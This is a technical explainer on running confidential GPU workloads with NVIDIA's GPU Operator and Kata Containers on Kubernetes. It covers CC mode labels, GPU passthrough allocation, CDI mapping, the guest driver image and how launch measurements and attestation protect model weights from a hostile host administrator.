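**Node Feature Discovery** inspects a node's processor and PCI devices and records what it finds as labels. NVIDIA supplies rules for it, which the administrator enables when installing the Operator. According to NVIDIA, in the technology preview a node with a Hopper GPU and either SEV-SNP or TDX received the label `nvidia.com/cc.capable=true`, and the Operator installed its confidential components only on nodes with that label. Kata's installer and the GPU Operator each include a copy of Node Feature Discovery, so NVIDIA instructs administrators to turn off the one in Kata's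 installer.

The VFIO Manager finds the node's NVIDIA GPUs and binds them to vfio-pci. It does the same for NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another in larger servers.

**The Confidential Computing Manager**, or CC Manager, sets the GPUs to the mode that the administrator has requested. CC mode was off by default in the technology preview but is now on by default. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* explains that the Operator installs the manager on every Kata node. People who use Kata without confidential computing have to turn CC mode off themselves, because Kata's non-confidential GPU configuration doesn't work with a GPU in CC mode.

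**The Kata Sandbox Device Plugin** counts the passthrough GPUs and registers them with the kubelet as `nvidia.com/pgpu`, the name pods use to request one. In a cluster with several GPU models, an administrator can configure the plugin to use model-specific names such as `nvidia.com/GH100_H100L_94GB`, so that a pod can request a particular model. The plugin also allocates a GPU when a pod starts.

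A fault in one component often shows up in another. For example, if the VFIO Manager fails to bind the GPUs, the node has a `pgpu` capacity of zero. The user sees only a pod stuck in `Pending` with the message "Insufficient nvidia.com/pgpu". The same message appears when other pods are using every GPU.

NVIDIA's documents differ on which component writes the host's CDI file, which the Kata runtime later uses to find the assigned GPU. *Reference Implementations* and *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* both name the NVIDIA Kata Manager, and the latter gives the file's path as `/var/run/cdi/nvidia.com-pgpu.yaml`. According to NVIDIA's architecture overview, the device plugin creates the file. Kata Containers and Red Hat both give its location as `/var/run/cdi/nvidia.yaml`.

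The current GPU Operator uses the Kata Sandbox Device Plugin instead of the Kata Manager. NVIDIA introduced the plugin and deprecated the Kata Manager in version 26.3.0, according to its release notes, and a sample installation of 26.3.1 does not run the Kata Manager. *Reference Implementations* calls for version 26.3.1 or later, so its description of the Kata Manager is probably left over from an earlier release.

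### Changing the CC mode

An administrator can set a default mode for the cluster and override it on individual nodes with the label `nvidia.com/cc.mode`. The accepted values are `on`, `off` and `ppcie`. `ppcie` is a Hopper mode for pods with several GPUs, and administrators can set it only on individual nodes. NVIDIA's download page for the manager, *k8s cc manager*, lists `devtools` instead of `ppcie`, as the technology preview's instructions did. The current installation guide no longer mentions `devtools`, so setting it through a label may not work.

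Switching a node from off to on works as follows:

1. The administrator removes all user workloads from the node.
2. The administrator sets `nvidia.com/cc.mode=on`.
3. The CC Manager evicts the Operator's other components from the node.
4. It unbinds the GPUs from vfio-pci.
5. It writes the new mode to each GPU and resets it.
6. It lets the other components return, so that the VFIO Manager can bind the GPUs again and the device plugin can advertise them.

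The first step, clearing user pods from the node, is easy to miss because the CC Manager removes only the Operator's own components. NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice for a failed mode change starts with checking for leftover workloads. If the reset goes ahead while a confidential pod is running, the pod loses the model in GPU memory and the session keys. Changing the cluster-wide default is riskier because it affects every node without its own label.

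The fourth step may be out of date. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, a preview of newer documentation, gives the same sequence without it. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the manager has changed or the newer list just leaves the step out.

The change takes a minute or two, and the manager reports the result in two more labels. One of them, `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state`, holds the last mode the manager successfully applied, or `failed` if the latest attempt failed. The change is complete when this label matches `nvidia.com/cc.mode`. In the technology preview, the state label held only `success` or `failed`, so scripts written for that version need updating.

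The other label, `nvidia.com/cc.ready.state`, is `true` when the mode is `on` or `ppcie` and `false` when it is `off`. Despite its name, it does not show the GPU's Ready state, a separate setting that software in the guest VM must turn on before the GPU accepts work. A node can therefore have `cc.ready.state=true` while its GPU cannot yet run any programs.

### One mode for every GPU on the node

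NVIDIA requires every GPU on a confidential node to be in CC mode and doesn't support nodes where only some are. It gives no reason for this. Each card stores its own mode, so the hardware doesn't obviously require the rule, but the Operator's software handles each node as having a single mode. The mode label covers the whole node, and the device plugin's default name for a GPU doesn't include its mode. On a mixed node, Kubernetes could therefore give a confidential pod a GPU with CC mode off. According to Kata Containers, the confidential configurations don't work with such a GPU.

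The rule can leave GPUs idle in a cluster that also runs ordinary GPU jobs. Suppose a company has four servers with eight GPUs each and needs three GPUs for confidential pods. It must set aside a whole server, and the other five GPUs in it sit idle unless more confidential work arrives. To use them for an ordinary training job, the administrator would have to stop the confidential pods, switch off CC mode, relabel the node and let the Operator install a host driver, then undo all of that afterwards.

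A confidential node can't run ordinary GPU containers because they need an NVIDIA driver on the host, and a confidential node has none. NVIDIA attributes the restriction to a limit of one container runtime per node, but this can't be the full explanation, because the Operator's own components run on the node as ordinary containers. Red Hat describes a similar restriction in its May 2026 account of OpenShift, where all the GPUs on a node belong to one runtime configuration until an administrator changes it. At that time, a Red Hat cluster also couldn't combine AMD and Intel confidential nodes.

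*Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to go to one confidential VM, even with single-GPU passthrough. Taken literally, this would rule out single-GPU pods on an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's overview and its release notes for version 1.0.0 apply the one-VM rule only to multi-GPU passthrough. The troubleshooting guide also shows a node with eight available GPUs and discusses GPUs that other pods are using. The stricter wording is therefore most likely a mistake, and eight single-GPU pods can share an eight-GPU server.

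Newer versions of the Operator partly remove the separation, but not for confidential pods. Since version 26.7.0, according to NVIDIA, containers and KubeVirt virtual machines can share a node's GPUs through Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer way for Kubernetes workloads to request devices. Sharing them this way requires the GPUCluster configuration resource, which can't be used alongside ClusterPolicy, the resource that holds the CC Manager's settings in the reference architecture.

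### Why the labels prove nothing to the model owner

Every component in this section runs on the untrusted host. In an on-premises deployment, the customer's administrator can replace the CC Manager with a modified copy, or turn CC mode off and then set `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state=on` with an ordinary Kubernetes command. They can also make the device plugin offer a different device from the one the pod requested.

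NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording a deployment's details, lists the `cc.mode` label as an item to confirm. Checking the label helps the people who run the cluster find honest mistakes. The model owner can't treat it as proof of the GPU's mode, because the administrator could have written the label without changing the GPU.

A hostile administrator can most easily use these components to deny service, for example by leaving a GPU unbound. That stops the pod but doesn't expose the weights. Starting the pod with CC mode off is more serious, so the model owner withholds the model key until the GPU itself provides signed evidence of its mode. A later section covers this evidence.

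The administrator also can't quietly turn CC mode off after the GPU passes that check, because doing so requires a reset that would wipe the weights from the GPU.

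## From pod request to attached GPU

Once a node is ready, a user can request a GPU in a few lines. This manifest is adapted from a sample by NVIDIA that adds two lists of numbers on the GPU:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: gpu-test
spec:
  containers:
    - name: vector-add
      resources:
        limits:
          memory: 16Gi
          nvidia.com/pgpu: "1"
      image: nvcr.io/nvidia/k8s/cuda-sample:vectoradd-cuda12.5.0-ubuntu22.04
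  restartPolicy: Never
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-snp
```

The `runtimeClassName` line selects a Kata configuration. The one here starts a guest VM with QEMU, a passthrough GPU and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel nodes use `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-tdx`, and `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu` starts a VM without memory encryption.

The `nvidia.com/pgpu` line requests one passthrough GPU without specifying which one. Before the VM can start, software on the host has to resolve that request to the address of a physical device.

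### Choosing a card

The Kubernetes scheduler looks for a node with a free `nvidia.com/pgpu` by comparing only counts. According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, pods can request these resources only in whole numbers, and containers can't share a device.

On the chosen node, the kubelet picks a free GPU, such as the one with the ID `vfio0`, and calls NVIDIA's sandbox device plugin to allocate it. The plugin replies with the device file that gives access to that GPU, and the kubelet records the assignment. Kubernetes lets a plugin recommend some devices over others, but NVIDIA hasn't implemented this in the sandbox plugin, so the plugin doesn't influence which free GPU the pod gets.

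### Why the device list arrives too late

Kubernetes starts a pod in two stages. The kubelet first has containerd create a sandbox, the environment that the pod's containers share, and then create each container inside it. The kubelet sends the device details only in the second stage. Containerd copies them into the OCI runtime specification, a standard description that the runtime uses to start the container.

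This works for ordinary containers because a device only has to be available when its container starts. But Kata starts the guest VM in the first stage, so QEMU needs the GPU's details before containerd has passed on the device list.

A hypervisor can attach a device when it launches a VM (cold-plug) or while the VM is running (hot-plug). NVIDIA's stack supports only cold-plug, which rules out hot-plug as a possible way to avoid the problem. In its NVIDIA configurations, Kata Containers sets `cold_plug_vfio` to `root-port`, a virtual PCIe slot, and `hot_plug_vfio` to `no-port`.

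Kata Containers describes this restriction as deliberate but doesn't explain it. Memory encryption can't be the whole reason, because the restriction also applies to Kata's non-confidential GPU configuration. The guest's start-up order may explain it better. NVRC, the first process in the guest VM, looks for GPUs, loads the driver and writes a list of the available GPUs before it starts the Kata agent. A GPU attached later would miss these steps.

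Another reason to attach the GPU early is that a confidential pod may have to pass attestation as soon as it boots, for example to get the password for a private image registry. A GPU that isn't attached yet can't supply evidence for that check.

Users lose little from the restriction, because Kubernetes doesn't change a container's assigned devices while the container exists. Even with hot-plug, a user couldn't add a GPU to a running container.

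In NVIDIA's older instructions for non-confidential Kata pods, the user solved the ordering problem by adding the annotation `cdi.k8s.io/gpu: "nvidia.com/pgpu=0"` to the manifest. The Kata runtime read the annotation when it created the sandbox. The number was the GPU's position on the PCI bus, so on a server with several GPUs, the user could name one card while Kubernetes allocated another.

Kubernetes developers have also discussed sending more information in the first stage. In a 2023 discussion of marquiz's proposal *Pass down resources to CRI*, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser pointed out that Kata already used the pod's total CPU and memory to size the sandbox. In the current stack, the Kata runtime gets the missing device information by querying the kubelet.

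### Asking the kubelet

The kubelet has already recorded which GPU it assigned, and it exposes that record through the Pod Resources API. *KEP-3695*, a Kubernetes design document, adds a `Get` call to this API. The caller supplies a pod's name and namespace, and the kubelet returns the devices assigned to each of the pod's containers. The older `List` call returns the same information for every pod on the node.

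The runtime makes this request through a local socket owned by root, `/var/lib/kubelet/pod-resources/kubelet.sock`. The kubelet answers from memory, and the design target is under 100 milliseconds for 99% of calls, so the lookup should barely delay the pod.

For the example pod, the reply contains the resource name `nvidia.com/pgpu` and the device ID `vfio0`. The runtime then uses CDI to find out which device file that ID refers to.

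### What the host's CDI file contains

The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a common format for telling container runtimes how to make a device available. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, defines a device name as `vendor.com/class=unique_name`, where the vendor and class together are the device's kind. A CDI file lists the devices of one kind and the changes a container needs to use each one, such as extra device files, mounted libraries or environment variables. Kubernetes still decides which pod gets which device.

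The device plugin writes the host's CDI file. An older sample from NVIDIA, slightly rearranged here, describes one GPU:

```yaml
cdiVersion: 0.5.0
kind: nvidia.com/pgpu
devices:
  - name: "0"
    containerEdits:
      deviceNodes:
        - path: /dev/vfio/10
```

The path in this sample is for VFIO's older, group-based interface. With iommufd, the path for the example GPU is `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`. The file doesn't list any NVIDIA libraries, because the host has no NVIDIA driver. The Kata runtime uses the file here mainly to look up the device file for a device name.

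According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4009*, device plugins can also send CDI names to the kubelet, which passes them to the container runtime. This doesn't solve Kata's problem because the names arrive with a container's device details, after the VM has started.

### Launching the VM with the GPU

The Kata runtime does the whole lookup while it creates the sandbox:

1. It calls the Pod Resources API and receives `nvidia.com/pgpu` and `vfio0`.
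2. It combines them into the CDI name `nvidia.com/pgpu=vfio0`.
3. It looks up that name in the host's CDI files and finds `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`.
4. It finds the PCI address of the card behind that file, `0000:21:00.0`.
5. It launches QEMU with an argument that attaches the card.

The argument tells QEMU to add a `vfio-pci` device. Kata Containers gives an example with these settings:

| Setting | Example value | Purpose |
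|---|---|---|
| `host` | `0000:21:00.0` | The card's address on the physical machine: PCI domain 0000, bus 21, device 00, function 0 |
| `bus` | `rp0` | The virtual root port that holds the card in the guest |
| `x-pci-vendor-id` | `0x10de` | The vendor number that the guest sees, here NVIDIA's |
| `x-pci-device-id` | `0x2321` | The model number that the guest sees |
| `iommufd` | An object's name | The object through which QEMU manages the GPU's access to memory |

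When the guest's kernel starts, it finds the GPU on its virtual PCI bus as it would on a physical machine.

The published description of these steps uses function names from Kata's older Go runtime, such as `coldPlugDevices()`. The newer Rust runtime also supports NVIDIA passthrough with QEMU, according to Vancsa, but its logs may contain different function names.

### Matching the GPU to a container

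Attaching the GPU gives it to the whole VM, but a pod can have several containers. If one container runs the model and another collects logs, the Kata agent needs to identify which one requested the GPU.

The host and the guest also number the same GPU differently. The host numbers its VFIO devices across the whole server, while NVIDIA's driver in the guest numbers only the GPUs attached to that guest. If a pod on an eight-GPU server gets only `vfio5`, that GPU is number 0 inside the guest.

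The Kata runtime connects the two names with an annotation that it adds when it creates the container. For the example pod, it is:

```yaml
cdi.k8s.io/vfio0: nvidia.com/gpu=0
```

The key comes from the host's device file, and the value names an entry in a second CDI file, which NVRC creates inside the guest. The agent looks up GPU 0 in that file and gives the container the device files and libraries listed there. The same card therefore has several names along the way:

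| Where | Name |
|---|---|
| Pod manifest | One `nvidia.com/pgpu` |
| Kubelet's record | `vfio0` |
| Host CDI name | `nvidia.com/pgpu=vfio0` |
| Host device file | `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0` |
| Host PCI address | `0000:21:00.0` |
| Guest CDI name | `nvidia.com/gpu=0` |
| Device file in the container | `/dev/nvidia0` |

The host and guest need separate CDI files. The host's file points to a VFIO device, which a CUDA program can't use directly. The guest's file lists NVIDIA device files and libraries, which exist only inside the guest VM. Keeping the files separate also lets an administrator change the host's software without having to match the driver version in the guest.

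### What goes wrong in practice

**The kubelet's lookup method is disabled.** On Kubernetes 1.32 or 1.33, if an administrator hasn't turned on `KubeletPodResourcesGet`, the pod gets a node but never starts. The error message in NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide ends with "PodResources API Get method disabled". Retries keep failing until the administrator enables the setting in the kubelet's configuration and restarts the kubelet.

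**The image takes too long to download.** The guest VM downloads the container images while the kubelet waits for the container to be ready. The kubelet times out after two minutes by default, while Kata's NVIDIA configurations allow 20 minutes, so the kubelet can time out while the images are still downloading normally. A node with a 1 Gbit/s connection can download at most 15 GB in two minutes, which leaves no time for unpacking, and AI images can be larger.

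NVIDIA now advises setting the kubelet's `runtimeRequestTimeout` to `20m` to match Kata's limit. Its early-access guide recommended only that the timeout exceed five minutes, so administrators who followed it may still have too low a value. For downloads that need more than 20 minutes, administrators also have to raise Kata's `create_container_timeout` and the agent's `agent.image_pull_timeout`. The kubelet assigns the GPU before the download starts, so no other pod can use it during the download.

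In a cluster with several GPU types, a pod that requests `nvidia.com/pgpu` can be given any of them. An AI model that needs an H200's larger memory might land on an H100 and fail to load. To prevent this, an administrator can set the plugin's `P_GPU_ALIAS` variable to an empty value, which gives each GPU type its own resource name. The plugin then stops offering `nvidia.com/pgpu`, so existing manifests that request it have to change.

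NVIDIA's guide sets this variable under `kataSandboxDevicePlugin.env`, while the Kata Containers instructions use `sandboxDevicePlugin.env`. NVIDIA's name is the safer choice with the validated GPU Operator, version 26.3.1, because the guide was written for that version. During early access, leaving the variable out produced model-specific names, but it now produces `nvidia.com/pgpu`.

Requesting a GPU also doesn't restrict a pod to nodes with a particular type of CPU. In a cluster with both AMD and Intel machines, a pod with the `snp` runtime class must run on an AMD node. NVIDIA's draft notes for version 1.1.0 include a sample configuration that adds a node selector to each runtime class so Kubernetes can schedule the pod on a suitable node. On clusters without those selectors, users can add one to the pod's manifest.

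**The agent's policy doesn't match containerd.** Users can create the Kata agent's security policy with genpolicy. The policy includes the OCI specification version that containerd uses. Kata Containers sets this to 1.2.1 in its test system, which is correct for containerd 2.1, but the project says containerd 2.2 needs 1.3.0. NVIDIA validated containerd 2.2.2, so a user who runs that version and copies the test system's setting will have the wrong version in the policy.

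### Dynamic Resource Allocation

Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) would be a better way to request a particular GPU model, but as of late 2026 it isn't supported for assigning GPUs to confidential Kata pods. With DRA, a driver publishes details of each device and a pod's claim describes what it needs, so the scheduler can choose a suitable device instead of only comparing counts. DRA became generally available in Kubernetes 1.34 and has been on by default since 1.35, according to CNCF's *Does Kubernetes DRA replace HAMi* (2026).

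Some of the necessary pieces exist. In the 2023 discussion, Kaiser asked whether the name of a resource claim would be enough to work out which devices to add to the sandbox. The kubelet can now also supply the CDI names of devices that DRA has allocated. Its `Get` call returns them if an administrator enables DRA and two Pod Resources settings, `KubeletPodResourcesGet` and `KubeletPodResourcesDynamicResources`.

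The DRA driver for NVIDIA GPUs can also prepare a card for passthrough. According to Kubernetes's release notes, version 0.4.0 added support for iommufd, which the Kata stack uses, and fixed a fault that stopped the driver's node component from starting when every GPU on the node was in passthrough mode, as is normal on a confidential node. But passthrough is still an alpha feature, off by default, and Kubernetes's guide, updated for version 0.5.0 in July 2026, covers only KubeVirt.

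KubeVirt is easier to support than Kata because it runs QEMU inside an ordinary container. The DRA driver can use CDI to put the VFIO device files in that container before QEMU starts. Kubernetes' *KEP-5304* describes a similar way to give the container a file with details such as the GPU's PCI address. Kata must start the VM before any of the pod's containers exist, so it can't use a file that Kubernetes will later mount in one of them.

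Kata Containers documents the lookup only for devices that a device plugin has allocated. NVIDIA's current component list for confidential containers includes the sandbox device plugin but no DRA driver, and the draft notes for version 1.1.0 don't add one. NVIDIA still maintains the plugin, and its download page shows an update in August 2026. In 2025, Superuser reported that Kaiser had presented DRA as part of NVIDIA's Kata stack, but the deployment instructions don't yet match that description.

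Running DRA and the sandbox device plugin on one node to experiment is risky. The DRA driver's guide lists NVIDIA's ordinary device plugin as unsupported on the same node, and the sandbox plugin would probably cause similar trouble, because each system could assign a GPU that the other had already assigned. Conflicts can also occur with DRA alone. The driver at first advertises each GPU as both a container device and a VFIO device, and the scheduler can allocate both before the driver prepares either one. The pod whose device is prepared second then fails to start.

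### What a hostile host can change

The whole path, up to the start of the VM, runs on the host, so an administrator can falsify every input to it:

| Input | What the administrator could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin's or kubelet's reply | Name a different GPU, or none | The pod gets another card, or no GPU |
| Host CDI file | Point `vfio0` at another device file | The runtime attaches the wrong device |
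| QEMU arguments | Use another PCI address, or false vendor and model numbers | A different device looks like the requested GPU on the guest's PCI bus |
| GPU annotation | Assign the GPU to another container | The wrong container in the pod gets the GPU |

The false model number is the most deceptive of these changes. NVRC checks the device's model number against a list of supported GPUs in the guest image, but the host can choose the number that the guest reads, so a match doesn't prove that the device is an NVIDIA GPU. The guest needs signed evidence from the GPU itself. A later section examines whether that evidence would expose a substituted card.

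Most false mappings only stop the pod from working or give it a slower card than the user requested. Swapping the GPUs of two pods doesn't give either pod the other's data, because a GPU in CC mode wipes its memory before it accepts a new session. The weights are at risk if the model owner releases the key without requiring valid GPU evidence, because the serving code might then send the weights to a device that doesn't protect them.

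A false annotation can do less damage because its value can only select an entry from the guest's own CDI file. The administrator can't use it to add a malicious library from the host, but could put extra mounts or environment variables in the host's CDI file or directly in the container specification. The agent's security policy has to block those changes, so it is as important for a GPU pod as for any other confidential pod.

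Genpolicy supports pods with passthrough GPUs, but the Kata Containers documentation doesn't specify whether the resulting policy restricts which container may use the GPU. Model owners should therefore keep untrusted containers out of the model's pod, even containers that never request a GPU.

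## The NVIDIA driver inside the guest

The GPU appears on the guest's virtual PCI bus, but the guest's kernel needs NVIDIA's driver to use it. In this stack, the driver is part of the guest VM's image. The image is stored on the untrusted host, so the model owner needs a way to detect a modified driver.

### Where the driver could go

The driver holds the GPU's session keys, so it can't run in the host's kernel, where ordinary GPU nodes keep it.

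The workload's container image could carry the driver instead, which would let the model owner choose the version. But the container would need permission to load code into the guest's kernel, and that code would have to match the kernel's version. A private image could also create a circular dependency, because the guest may have to pass attestation before it can download the image, but it needs the driver in that image to collect evidence from the GPU.

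A third option is to install the driver when the VM boots. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for running containers, has a service that compiles NVIDIA's driver from source on the first boot. A long-lived server compiles the driver only once, but Kata starts a new VM for every pod and would have to compile it each time. Flatcar also offers prebuilt drivers, which make a new machine ready sooner. The CPU's launch measurement would cover only the installer, so the guest itself would have to check the downloaded driver.

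| Location | Trust | Start-up | Upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The host's kernel holds the GPU session keys | Fastest, because the driver is already running | One per node, interrupting all its GPU pods |
| Container image | The image's signature has to cover the driver | Larger download for each pod | Each image's owner handles their own |
| Installed at boot | The guest has to verify what it downloads | Download and perhaps compilation for each pod | Change the version that the installer fetches |
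| Guest image | The launch measurement covers the driver | The guest only has to load the driver | New image, new reference values, restarted pods |

Building the driver into the guest image makes upgrades harder, but the driver is ready before any container starts and the CPU's attestation evidence covers it. This approach also separates the workload from the host's software. According to Superuser, NVIDIA's Kaiser said in 2025 that host changes are much less likely to break a workload with its own kernel and libraries.

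### Building the guest image

The guest image consists of two files, Kata's standard Linux kernel and a root filesystem that holds all the other software. Kata Containers builds the root filesystem in two stages, mostly with the scripts `nvidia_chroot.sh` and `nvidia_rootfs.sh`.

The first stage assembles a full Ubuntu system in a directory on the build machine. There, the build compiles NVIDIA's kernel modules for the current Kata kernel, signs them and installs the other NVIDIA packages. Kernel modules, which are code that Linux loads into a running kernel, generally work only with the kernel version they were compiled for, so a new Kata kernel needs newly compiled modules even if the NVIDIA driver version stays the same. Signing the modules lets a kernel that enforces signing reject modules from anyone else.

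The second stage copies only the necessary files into a new directory and leaves the rest of Ubuntu behind. Kata's build system then packages the result as either an initial RAM disk (initrd), which the VM loads into memory at boot, or a disk image. These components remain:

| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| NVRC | Starts first and sets up the GPU |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | Operate the GPU |
| NVIDIA user libraries | Give programs access to the kernel modules |
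| NVIDIA tools | Initialise the GPU and describe it to containers |
| Kata agent | Starts and manages the containers |
| Attestation agent, Confidential Data Hub and a small API server | Collect evidence and obtain secrets |
| CRI-O pause container | Supports downloading container images inside the guest |
| BusyBox | Provides basic commands, libraries and a linker |
| Supporting files | Include the list of supported GPU models |

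NVIDIA calls this image distroless because it lacks the usual contents of a Linux distribution. NVIDIA says it chose this design to reduce the attack surface. Fewer programs also mean fewer security fixes, each of which would require a new image. The image probably still has a command shell, because BusyBox normally includes one, and the Kata agent's policy has to stop the host from using that shell.

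Image size also affects memory use. *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (Kulke, 2024) estimates that an initrd takes up about twice its size in memory in the worst case, because the compressed copy stays there beside the unpacked files. A disk image avoids most of this extra memory use because the guest reads files only when it needs them.

### From boot to a working GPU

In the single-GPU example, QEMU has just launched the VM with one card attached. The kernel mounts the root filesystem and starts NVRC, which prepares the GPU before any container exists:

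1. It scans the PCI bus for NVIDIA GPUs.
2. It loads the NVIDIA kernel modules and waits for the driver to initialise. During this step, the driver also starts the GPU's firmware.
3. It creates the device files, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, that programs use to reach the driver.
4. It runs `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's management tool, to initialise the GPU hardware.
5. It runs `nvidia-ctk cdi generate` to write the guest's CDI file.
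6. It starts the Kata agent as a separate process.

After this, NVRC continues to manage the GPU while the agent manages the containers. According to NVIDIA, NVRC also checks the health of the helper programs it started.

The guest's CDI file describes the GPU as if the guest were an ordinary GPU server. A shortened example might look like this:

```yaml
cdiVersion: 0.5.0
kind: nvidia.com/gpu
devices:
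  - name: "0"
    containerEdits:
      deviceNodes:
        - path: /dev/nvidia0
        - path: /dev/nvidiactl
      mounts:
        - hostPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.<version>
          containerPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.<version>
```

Here `hostPath` is a path inside the guest VM because the guest is the container's host. A real file lists more libraries and can set environment variables.

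When the Kata runtime requests the container, the agent adds the device files and libraries from this entry to the container's specification and starts the container. The application can then use the GPU as it would on an ordinary server.

### What the container image has to supply

A CUDA program depends on software from both the guest image and the container image:

| Layer | Example | Source |
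|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | `nvidia.ko` | Guest image |
| Driver's user library | `libcuda.so` | Guest image, which the agent makes available in the container |
| CUDA runtime | `libcudart.so` | Container image |
| Application | Model server | Container image |

The application calls the CUDA runtime, which calls the driver's user library, which calls the kernel driver. Ordinary GPU nodes divide the software similarly. NVIDIA tells administrators of these nodes to install the driver on the host but not the CUDA Toolkit, the development package that includes the runtime.

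The driver's user library and kernel modules must come from the same release, so the agent, not the container image, supplies the library. But a newer driver can run programs that use an older CUDA runtime. For example, NVIDIA's 2023 instructions pair a CUDA 11.7 sample with driver 535.86.05, from the CUDA 12.2 generation.

A container whose CUDA version is too new for the driver may fail. NVIDIA's forward-compatibility packages address this by putting a newer `libcuda.so` in the container image that works with an older kernel driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit can configure these packages, and version 1.18.1 fixed a bug that had prevented this in some containers. Kata's GPU guide doesn't cover forward compatibility, so users should test it before relying on it. `libcuda.so` helps encrypt data for the GPU, but the CPU's launch measurement doesn't cover a copy from the container image, so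 the model owner has to rely on the image's signature instead.

Kata doesn't support Alpine or other container images that use the musl C library. NVIDIA's libraries are built for glibc, the more common alternative. Distroless container images don't work either, although the guest image is distroless. Kata gives no reason, but such containers may lack system files that the added libraries need. Kata recommends starting from an NVIDIA CUDA base image.

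It can be hard to find out which driver a guest image contains. NVIDIA listed driver "R580 TRD 3" for its early-access release, but its component list for version 1.0.0 gives the guest kernel as 6.18.5 and doesn't mention the driver. The GPU Operator's version doesn't identify the driver either, because the Operator installs no driver on these nodes.

NVIDIA's configuration template instructs administrators to run `nvidia-smi` inside a running guest VM, but also prohibits SSH, root shells and running commands in containers from outside. A test pod that runs `nvidia-smi` as its own command and writes the result to its log would avoid this conflict.

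### How the launch measurement covers the driver

The customer's administrator could replace the driver in the guest image with one that copies model weights to shared memory. The launch measurement has to reveal the change, so that Trustee withholds the model key.

On AMD processors, the host gives the VM its starting memory one page at a time, and the security processor updates a running hash for each page. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes the calculation for the company's own Kata-based product, Contrast:

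LD = Hash(previous LD ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

LD is the launch digest, and ‖ means concatenation. Each digest depends on the one before it, so changing any page changes the final digest.

By default, this isn't enough to protect the driver. As *SNPGuard* (2024) points out, the measurement normally covers only the guest's firmware, which then loads the kernel and other software. QEMU's `kernel-hashes=on` setting extends it to the kernel, initrd and kernel command line, according to Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD*. The slides for KVM Forum's *securing linux vm boot with amd sev measurement* describe the mechanism:

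1. QEMU calculates hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line and puts them in a reserved area of the firmware's memory.
2. The security processor includes that area in the launch measurement.
3. The firmware loads the three items from the host and checks them against the hashes.

If the administrator changes the initrd and QEMU records its new hash, the launch measurement changes. If the administrator makes QEMU record the old hash instead, the measurement stays the same, but the firmware won't load the modified initrd. Turning off `kernel-hashes` doesn't help either, because the reserved area would then lack the expected hashes.

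This protects the image's integrity but not its secrecy, because the host can still read it. Exposing the driver does little harm because it is a public product, but nobody should put model keys or passwords in a guest image.

When the root filesystem is an initrd, its hash covers the driver directly. A disk image needs another step, using a Linux feature called dm-verity. The image's builder hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats until one root hash remains. The root hash goes on the kernel command line or in a small initrd, so the launch measurement covers it. As the guest reads each block, the kernel checks it against this tree of hashes.

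Kulke demonstrated the disk protection by writing "CoCo" to a file on a protected disk and then changing it to "DoCo" in the raw image. Reading the file produced an error. A damaged disk image can boot and fail only when the guest reads the damaged block, whereas the firmware checks an initrd before the kernel starts.

Kata builds both formats, and NVIDIA seems to have switched from one to the other. The early-access guide describes an initrd that contains the whole root filesystem, while NVIDIA lists dm-verity among the guest kernel's features in version 1.0.0.

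Intel's TDX spreads the same information over several registers. On Google's confidential VMs, for example, one register holds the firmware's measurement and others hold the measurements of the remaining boot steps, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. A model owner who supports both processor makers therefore needs separate reference values for each.

Two pods with the same guest image can also have different measurements. Users can add kernel parameters, such as the address of the Trustee server, through a pod annotation, and the measurement covers the whole kernel command line. On AMD, the measurement also depends on the number of virtual CPUs. Kata puts the hash of the agent's policy in a separate field of AMD's attestation report, so changing the policy doesn't change the launch measurement.

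NVIDIA's 2023 preview lacked this protection. Its guest image was an Ubuntu 22.04 initrd with a Python verification program that ran as a pre-start hook, just before a container started. If the GPU passed verification, the program switched it to the Ready state, which allows it to accept work.

An administrator could have replaced the hook with one that always approved the GPU, and no remote check would have caught it. In the current design, NVRC now sets up the GPU, and a server outside the guest decides whether to release secrets. The current image's component list no longer includes the Python verifier.

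### Upgrading the driver

On an ordinary GPU node, the administrator upgrades one driver for every container. In the confidential stack, an upgrade requires these steps:

1. The builder compiles and signs the new kernel modules and produces a new guest image.
2. The model owner calculates the new launch measurement from trusted copies of the firmware, kernel and image.
3. The model owner adds the result to Trustee's reference values.
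4. The administrator installs the new image on the nodes.
5. The administrator replaces each running pod, because its guest VM still has the old driver.
6. The model owner removes the old reference values.

The model owner should keep the old values until the last pod has moved, because an old pod that restarts will need them. Keeping them permanently would let the administrator go back to an image with a known security flaw and still get the model key.

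The GPU's own evidence also includes the driver version. In the 2023 preview, the verifier compared it with reference values that NVIDIA had signed. A new driver may therefore need NVIDIA's approval as well as the model owner's.

Most users will get new drivers through Kata releases instead of building their own. NVIDIA recommends the Kata Lifecycle Manager, which automates upgrades on the nodes. Even a Kata release with the same NVIDIA driver can change the kernel or another part of the guest image, and therefore the measurement. NVIDIA's draft notes for version 1.1.0 include a move to a newer Kata, which could have this effect. If a customer installs such an update without telling the model owner, running pods continue to work, but replacement pods can't get the model key.

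NVIDIA's *Attestation* covers only a test installation of Trustee and refers readers to the Confidential Containers project for production use. Its configuration template requires the guest image's hash to be in Trustee's reference values before Trustee releases any production key. The template also includes a test in which a modified guest image must fail.

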